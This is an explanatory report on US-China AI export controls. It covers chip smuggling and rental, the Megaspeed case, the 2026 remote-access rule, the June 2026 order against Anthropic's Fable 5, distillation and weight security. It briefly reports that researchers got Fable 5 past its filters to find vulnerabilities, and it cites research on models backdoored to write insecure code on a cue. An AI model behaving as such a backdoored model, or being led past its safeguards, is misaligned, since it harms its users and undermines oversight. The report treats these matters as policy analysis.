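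A finished model does not show how its developer got the computing power. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. American rules keep those chips out of China. If DePue is right, the companies may still have rented the chips abroad, which many in the industry regarded as legal.

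### Chips that Washington permits

Legal purchases of H200s and weaker Nvidia cards are the easiest route to trace. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the H200 sales, which were meant to keep China using American chip designs, help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips.

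The range of permitted chips may grow. On 20 November Trump said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He said he could accept selling none, but that China would then make its own. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in an interview that week he suggested Blackwell sales might begin in two or three years, when better chips exist. That would bring back something like the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

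### Diverted chips

Diversion often begins with a sale that looks lawful. A company outside China orders servers, names itself or a local data centre as the final user, and then ships them on. The manufacturer may know only what the buyer put on the form. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged a Chinese citizen, Li Ming, with lying to the American server maker Super Micro about who was buying its equipment and where it would end up, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*.

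The charge concerns false statements because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its government does act against fraud, according to Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, a partly AI-compiled digest of press reports. A shipment that breaks American law may therefore break Singapore's law only because someone made false statements about it.

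The best-known estimate, from a 2025 study for CNAS, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The researchers had no shipping records, so they inferred the number from public evidence of the trade. If all 140,000 chips had been H100s, they would have come to nearly three times what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years.

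Later figures have not narrowed the range much. Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation, cites unnamed experts who thought smuggling networks had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips. It does not give the period or method behind this estimate, and the experts may have relied on the same evidence as CNAS.

Criminal cases give a minimum for the number of smuggled chips. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. They recently accused a Californian man of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 8,000 chips at the roughly $37,500 per chip that H200 servers fetched in China in 2025. This one alleged case is close to the bottom of the CNAS range for all of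 2024, which suggests that the true total for that year was well above the bottom, assuming the allegation holds up and 2024 was not unusually quiet.

### Chips for rent abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted chips remotely by sending its data and code to a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, then downloading the trained model's weights. The company renting out the chips is often a "neocloud", whose main business is buying AI chips and renting them to others. The Institute for Security and Technology calls renting a path of least resistance for buyers who cannot import the chips.

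For years Washington mostly allowed companies to rent computing power to Chinese customers. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) describes the American position as tolerating rentals to companies like Alibaba while objecting to Chinese ownership of the data centres. BIS did issue one warning, in May 2025. It told suppliers to treat training models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, and said a foreign company that did such training could be put on the Entity List (Mondaq). Ordinary commercial work appeared to be safe.

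The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh takes these figures from a Nikkei Asia report and does not explain how the institute reached them, so the precision of these projections is unknown. If a quarter is right, renting adds a third to what Chinese companies have at home. Epoch AI's figure for China, just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excludes rentals. Adding a third would have raised it to almost 7%, still far behind the United States.

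Washington has some advantages when Chinese developers rent chips instead of owning them. A data-centre operator can cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a chip once it is in China. The operator can also find out who its customers are, and perhaps what they are training, which would help a government worried about dangerous models as well as one worried about China. But developers keep the weights of models they train on rented chips. These are as useful as weights trained on chips they own, and cutting off access later does not take them back.

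### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, among others. American investigators suspect that it also helped send chips to China, which would be a crime. The company grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, and took its current name in 2023. In 2024 it committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. That would buy roughly 50,000 to 80,000 chips at $25,000 to $37,500 each. By the end of 2025, Bloomberg had reported that Megaspeed was Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia.

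A BIS official visited one of its Malaysian data centres in September 2024. According to Tayyar's summary, the inspectors worried because some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, ready to ship elsewhere after they left. They also suspected that some chips had already reached China but had no conclusive evidence. Unopened boxes are a weak clue, because a company still filling a data centre will have some.

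In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, the businesswoman who ran it. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports these events from a joint statement by the two departments.

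Accounts of what happened next conflict. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing, some of them possibly straight from Nvidia. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship. Nvidia's own inquiry found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed denied the allegations in a statement of 23 December 2025, saying there was "no evidence of any violations concerning the illicit transfer of chips". The American departments' joint statement referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". The Singapore charges against Li Ming, whom the Wall Street Journal has linked to Megaspeed's management, do not name the company.

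The case became front-page news in November 2026, when reports emerged of an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. National Herald's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang resigns, CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* says American intelligence agencies reportedly suspect her of working for Beijing. China denies the allegation, and no court has ruled on it. Jensen Huang admitted to staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife and resigned on 12 November, though Nvidia gave no reason. Trump said he believed Jensen Huang had not known of the alleged link to Chinese intelligence.

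Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. It said senior American officials had given it confidence that his return posed no risk to national security, and that its own independent investigation would continue (Mint's *‘We will continue to grow’*). Members of Congress from both parties objected, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). On the same day, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, confirmed that the investigation of Megaspeed and Alice Huang was still open.

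Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, which it had never put on the Entity List. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, like Jensen Huang, favours selling American chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. If so, the delay was a diplomatic choice that more inspectors would not have prevented. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons, have asked the administration to preserve all its records on Nvidia's exports to China (Financial Express' *Jensen Huang resigns from NVIDIA, Colette Kress appointed as Interim CEO*).

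### The November 2026 rule

BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November, four days after the resignation. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the scandal had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The scandal may explain the timing, but a rule this detailed probably took more than a few days to write, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls it long-awaited. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work.

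The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, as its text specified. Holland & Knight, writing after publication, gives the same date, but the Associated Press story on ETV Bharat says the rule took effect immediately.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. VOA puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies about 36,000 TPP each. By either estimate, the limit is low enough that Megaspeed's reported purchases would exceed it many times over.

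An operator cannot get under the limit by splitting a large cluster between two buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them work as a single pool. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators. That would work poorly for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips in constant communication, but reasonably well for running a finished model for customers.

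The rule makes suppliers responsible for finding out who the tenants are. A supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier had knowledge, unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The same duty applies when a tenant from a third country trains models on a Chinese company's behalf.

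Chips already installed abroad are also affected. If a data centre in Jakarta starts renting to Chinese customers above the threshold next year, it will need a licence for chips it bought legally this year. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one.

BIS also said the existing ban on supplying chips "for" a Chinese company had always covered data centres where such a company was the indirect buyer or used more than half of the computing power remotely. It advised companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report their own violations. In BIS's view, some of the rentals that the industry thought Washington tolerated may therefore have been illegal.

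A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer is, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they file monthly reports listing the parties, products and quantities. When BIS reviews licence applications, it will consider how well each country's export controls work and how much its government cooperates on enforcement. Malaysia had already begun to respond to American pressure. Its trade minister said shortly before the rule came out that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

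The rule exempts computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products, services or content. The exemption could help Chinese social media and shopping companies with large foreign businesses, but the data centre has to file a report with BIS to use it. It may be difficult to police, since the chips used to recommend videos can also train a language model, and an inspector cannot tell from the hardware which task it was used for.

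According to Legal 500, BIS has not said what would persuade it to grant a data-centre licence, exactly how the recommender exception will work, or what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no licence when the 90 days run out. The licensing criteria matter a lot because "case-by-case" review would allow BIS to approve most rentals or hardly any. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

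On 17 November, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the restrictions, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still received Trump in Shenzhen that week, and China's account of their meeting did not mention chips.

The rule also does not cover chips that Chinese developers rent in the United States. BIS controls exports, so it has attached the licence requirement to chips that go into foreign data centres, and a chip in Virginia has not been exported even if a developer in Beijing rents it. The Remote Access Security Act would bring some remote use of computers in the United States under export control law. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but the Senate had not passed it by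 the time of the November rule.

### Can the government enforce this?

BIS is small for the work it now has. In 2025 it had roughly 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million to control exports of everything from machine tools to missile parts. According to the CNAS study of smuggling, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since raised the budget, but Megaspeed alone planned to spend about ten times the 2025 budget on chips.

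The November rule gets around this by making suppliers do much of the checking. They know their customers better than BIS does, and the threat of prosecution gives them a reason to look, but they also earn money from every sale. Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed show the difficulty, if the New York Times is right that chips kept reaching a subsidiary after the parent company went on the "no sell" list. Putting Megaspeed on the Entity List might not have stopped those shipments, because Trump had suspended the list's extension to affiliates for much of that period.

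The Chip Security Act, which some members of Congress introduced in 2025, is now part of the defence bill. As introduced, it would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. For example, a server in Singapore could send a message to a chip whose owner says it is in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so no other machine can answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip in Johor can reply within a few milliseconds, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is not in China,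 though a slow one might only mean that the network is congested.

Nvidia's main objection in 2025 was that back doors and remote off-switches would give hackers a way in and make foreign customers distrust American chips. The bill as introduced required location checks but not an off-switch, though it did direct officials to study further security features. The worry about customers is more persuasive, because Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, and buyers in friendlier countries could become suspicious too. Nvidia has since developed optional software that lets data-centre operators locate their own chips, so the technical obstacles are probably manageable.

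Location checks would help most against diversion. They would not stop a company in Hangzhou from remotely using a chip that stays in Johor. BIS staff would also have to follow up whenever a chip stopped responding, which can happen for ordinary reasons such as a repair or a power cut.

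## Can the barrier cover AI models as well as chips?

A trained model is much harder to track than a chip. An inspector can count the chips in a warehouse, and a timed message can show roughly where one is, but anyone who gets a model's weights can copy them endlessly. Customers can also use a model over a network while its weights stay on the developer's servers. A competitor who never sees the weights can still train another model on a large number of the first model's answers, a method called distillation.

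The US government has tried to control two of these routes. A January 2025 rule covered weights, and a June 2026 order covered access to two Anthropic models. Neither is still in force. US officials have so far responded to distillation mostly with accusations and warnings.

### The 2025 rule on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule set country quotas on chips and also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is about what 10,000 H100s could do in four months at full speed. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, but it is convenient for regulators because developers know it before anyone has tested the model.

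The rule left out open-weight models because, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can contain a model's distribution once its developer has published it. A developer could therefore post its weights on the internet for everyone, including the Chinese army, but needed permission to send them privately to one company in India.

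BIS never enforced the control on weights, and enforcement would have done little to restrict ordinary use. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that when customers use a model over a network, its weights never leave the developer's servers. A control on weights therefore mainly affects the developer's own foreign staff, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

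### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that caught requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and biology and passed them to an older model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those filters, and Anthropic reserved it for organisations in Project Glasswing, which would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the project, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

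Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the filters. Their report reached the White House. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter instead.

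The letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy that Bloomberg saw. BIS had used the same kind of letter to restrict Nvidia's H20.

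Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation covering exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

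Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. "Foreign national" covered anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including a customer in London and some of Anthropic's own engineers. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, since a network address shows only roughly where a user is. ISACA, an association of information technology professionals, notes that restricting access by location would have been technically simpler. Many people also use a model through their employer's software. Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that these employers may also have to find out which foreign employees and contractors can use the model, directly or through systems that send requests automatically.

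The order was poorly matched to the danger. Officials feared that someone would use Fable 5 to attack computer systems, which an American criminal can do as well as a foreign one. Export law gave the Commerce Department power only over foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the American criminal would have kept access. Anthropic already did not offer Claude in China, so most of the foreign customers who lost the models were in other countries. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell AI chips to China would keep American models from Britain.

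### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, gave the government's reason for the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, that the method made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On this account, the order was a reluctant last resort.

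Anthropic objected that the method was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen the method find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also argued that no developer could make a model impossible to trick, so recalling models for flaws like this one would stop nearly all new releases. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

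If those results are right, a Chinese model would have given hostile users anything the order kept from them. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, also thought the response was "way out of line" with the findings (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). The government has not published comparably detailed evidence for its view.

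Officials still had some reason to worry on 12 June. The model was three days old, one bypass can lead to others, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal way around the safeguards. The company had also spent months describing Mythos as too risky for general release. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that the bypass was trivial. The two claims are compatible if, as Anthropic says, the bypass reached only harmless material at the edge of what the filters block.

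### Whether access is an export

The lawyers mainly doubted that a person who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as release, and three older BIS opinions listed by Mayer Brown treated the use of software over a network as outside export control.

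The government could argue that distillation changes this, since a user who asks enough questions can reproduce part of the model. The Harvard essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to a finished program. Export rules on releases to foreigners cover the source code that programmers write but not the finished program, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, recover something like the source code from it. If that possibility does not make the program a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers one.

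Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer could count as technology if it explained how to build a cyber weapon. This argument would support a ban on particular answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign access only if the filters did not work, which is the issue in the dispute over Amazon's report.

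The letter had other weaknesses. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it against all foreigners. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not have restricted access through a chatbot at all, Gizmodo reports. The House also voted for the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to restrict remote access. The November rule on data centres avoids this problem because it controls shipments of chips.

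### How the order ended

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. The company asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company says in its complaint that no export classification covers access to a model hosted by its developer.

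On 26 June Lutnick lifted part of the restriction. A second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, and let its own foreign staff use the model again. Fable 5 remained banned. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so restoring it first makes sense if officials cared most about knowing who the users were. On the same day OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, which the administration had requested but not ordered.

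Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for joint research. Legion had sued a week before the withdrawal, which left the court with no active order to stop, so the case may never settle whether access to a model is an export.

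The 18 days improved safety somewhat by producing a slightly better filter and closer government testing, but they probably did nothing to slow China. People using Mythos 5 to repair software also lost access to it. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the order hurt defenders and angered Europeans.

Anthropic might have agreed to the same testing without a shutdown. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against arbitrary use of that power. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the episode on the lack of both a standard way to assess such risks and proportionate remedies. A safety law could provide both and apply to Americans too.

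### Distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. Anthropic and most other leading American developers forbid this in their terms of use, but it is not generally a crime.

American complaints about Chinese companies go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers noticed people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out of OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the leading American models with much less computing power. OpenAI then said it was reviewing signs of improper distillation, and Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation.

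The companies published more detail in February 2026. OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on China. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports larger numbers that Anthropic gave in September. The numbers cover different periods, so the last column of the table converts them to daily averages.

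| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

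The February accusations evidently did not end the practice, though Anthropic may have become better at spotting it. The company says it identified the campaigns from network addresses, data about the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. It also says the questions concentrated on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. Outsiders cannot check the attribution without the company's records, and Anthropic competes with these firms and has long lobbied for chip controls. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*) that the Chinese models had gained substantially but that the company could not say exactly how much.

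Other evidence supports the general charge. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and called this the "critical core" of how they develop their own, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). They may have relied partly on information from the American developers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) is more independent. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using the output of American models in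 increasingly sophisticated ways. None of this shows how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from distillation.

China's embassy called an April White House memo on distillation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. The commerce ministry gave a more substantial reply to the September advisory, saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, learn from each other's models this way and that calling it an attack was a double standard. It promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the disagreement is about fake accounts, scale and broken terms of use.

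The American government has so far left most of the defence against distillation to the developers. In October, Anthropic reported early results suggesting that its new safeguards reduce the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99% while blocking fewer than 0.1% of innocent requests. These are the company's own figures, and distillers will adapt. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that developers have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to access. Developers earn money from each new customer, so they have a reason not to make signing up too hard.

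Both sides of the chip debate use distillation as evidence. Critics say that it weakens the controls, because a developer that learns from an American model needs less computing power for its own research. Anthropic says that it shows the controls are working, since Chinese companies would not need to copy if they had enough chips, and large-scale copying also takes advanced chips. Both arguments can be right if distillation reduces the need for computing power without eliminating it. Distillation is also limited as a way to catch up, because a developer can only learn from a model that someone else has already built and released. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in the April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American developers get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to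 steal AI secrets* (2026).

Distillation could make AI more dangerous even where it does little to narrow the gap between the countries. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer who wants a capable model has little reason to train it on the original's refusals. The copy's safety would then depend heavily on whether the Chinese developer adds its own safeguards.

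### Protecting weights from theft

Distillation gives a rival an imperfect imitation of a model, but stolen weights would give it the model itself. The developer could not then monitor the model's use or cut off access, and filters like those Anthropic put around Fable 5 would not help.

The usual measure of protection is a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research institute RAND. Its five security levels are defined by the attackers a developer could probably keep out. Level one covers amateurs, level two covers professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level three covers criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Level four covers the ordinary operations of the leading state services, and level five covers operations that one of the most capable states has made a top priority. Nevo and colleagues judged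 level five out of reach at the time and thought developers would need help from national security agencies to get there.

Anthropic adopted stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said they were meant to stop most non-state attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. That is roughly level three on RAND's scale, at best. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind uses the same scale to recommend how well it should protect models of different abilities, but it does not claim to have put those protections in place.

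A developer at level three has done a lot to guard against criminal groups, but may have done little to stop a determined Chinese intelligence service. Government help with security could address both dangers. It would also raise fewer legal problems than the June order, and customers would hardly notice it.

### Published weights

Developers in both countries publish the weights of some of their models. Licence rules can't control weights once they are public, but a government can still limit the chips a rival uses to run the model. Chip limits matter for a state or company that wants to run a large model for millions of users, but much less for a small group that needs only one copy.

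An American rule against publication would not bind Chinese developers, which now supply many of the most popular open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily and tend to watch prices, so the share among all AI users is probably lower. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model the day after the Fable 5 order in response to it. Training a model takes far longer than a day, so only the timing and the advertising can have been a response. But the advertising was fair, since no government can switch off a model that customers run on their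 own machines.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses the choice to publish by asking who would otherwise have to wait. In this model each group finds a substitute for an unpublished model at a constant rate λ, by developing one, stealing one or using a competitor's. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is

e^(−λt)

Publication gives everyone the model at once, so this is also the share of the model's usefulness that publication adds for the group at that date. Commey's baseline rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, who include the volunteers and small organisations that maintain much of the world's software. After one year, publication has added 39% of the model's usefulness for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. For small-time criminals with no other route to the model, it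 adds almost 100%.

With these numbers, keeping a model unpublished holds back petty criminals the most and a rival state, the usual target of a security barrier, the least. The rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured them. Commey finds that the best policy depends on the inputs and can be controlled access, a head start for defenders, publication with safeguards, or publication with hardly any safeguards.

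The case for restricting publication is strongest when a model would let many unskilled people do serious damage. A published model can't be recalled, and users can remove its safeguards, although these may still deter casual misuse. But restriction deprives defenders, researchers and small countries of a tool they can inspect and adapt, while a capable state soon gets an equivalent. Publication can also protect privacy, because a hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to a developer.

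A head start for defenders is a compromise, and Project Glasswing gives selected organisations something like one. It works only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate μ and the release comes after τ years, Commey's assumptions imply that the chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If the release comes after six months and adversaries find substitutes at the baseline rate, defenders who need three months on average (μ = 4) succeed about 74% of the time. Defenders who need a year (μ = 1) succeed about 32% of the time. The speed of repair therefore matters as much as keeping the model secret, and a government can speed up repairs by paying people to fix software.

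The United States can impose such a delay on its own developers, but the delay ends early if a Chinese developer publishes a comparable model. Delaying publication of the most dangerous models beyond that point would require cooperation from Chinese developers or Beijing.

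## How do the two countries guard their supply chains against each other?

Controls on chips and models stop technology from leaving a country, while supply-chain security deals with what a country buys from a rival. Governments worry that the rival's products might contain hidden flaws or send data home, so they can ban some of them. They also worry that the rival could stop supplying essential goods, so they can look for other sources.

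Chinese open-weight models raise both problems. An American company that builds on one may inherit a flaw it cannot detect, and the developer may later stop publishing new versions.

### Chinese products in American systems

American legislators usually explain their worry with the history of telephone equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that gear from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, argues that AI models are following the same pattern and will be harder to remove, because anyone can copy a model, rename it and build it into something else.

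The Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek's services in January 2025, and the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states followed, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. In an order dated 24 July 2026 and published in October, the Department of Homeland Security told all civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. It acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier when a council of federal agencies recommends it. The order also covers other companies' software built on DeepSeek's models.

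The department's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own app and online service. It said the company keeps its servers in China, where the state has wide powers to inspect them, and that questions federal employees type could reveal government plans. An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers would avoid that problem. The department also said the models might contain malware or other weaknesses, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the research the department cited had found flaws in the iPhone app.

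The weights could still contain a flaw. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to write insecure code only when a particular cue appears in the request, and that ordinary safety training may not remove the behaviour. Nobody can yet rule this out by inspecting the weights. But the same risk applies to any model whose developer the user does not trust, and nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has done this.

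### The argument over open-weight models

The federal government has not restricted private use of Chinese models. Officials have discussed doing so since July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap open-weight model not far behind the best American ones. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story, describes a milder plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. One target would be Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs partly on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said it uses few Chinese models and runs them only through American providers. In September, Reuters found that a federal website about proposed regulations was using an Alibaba model for its search function.

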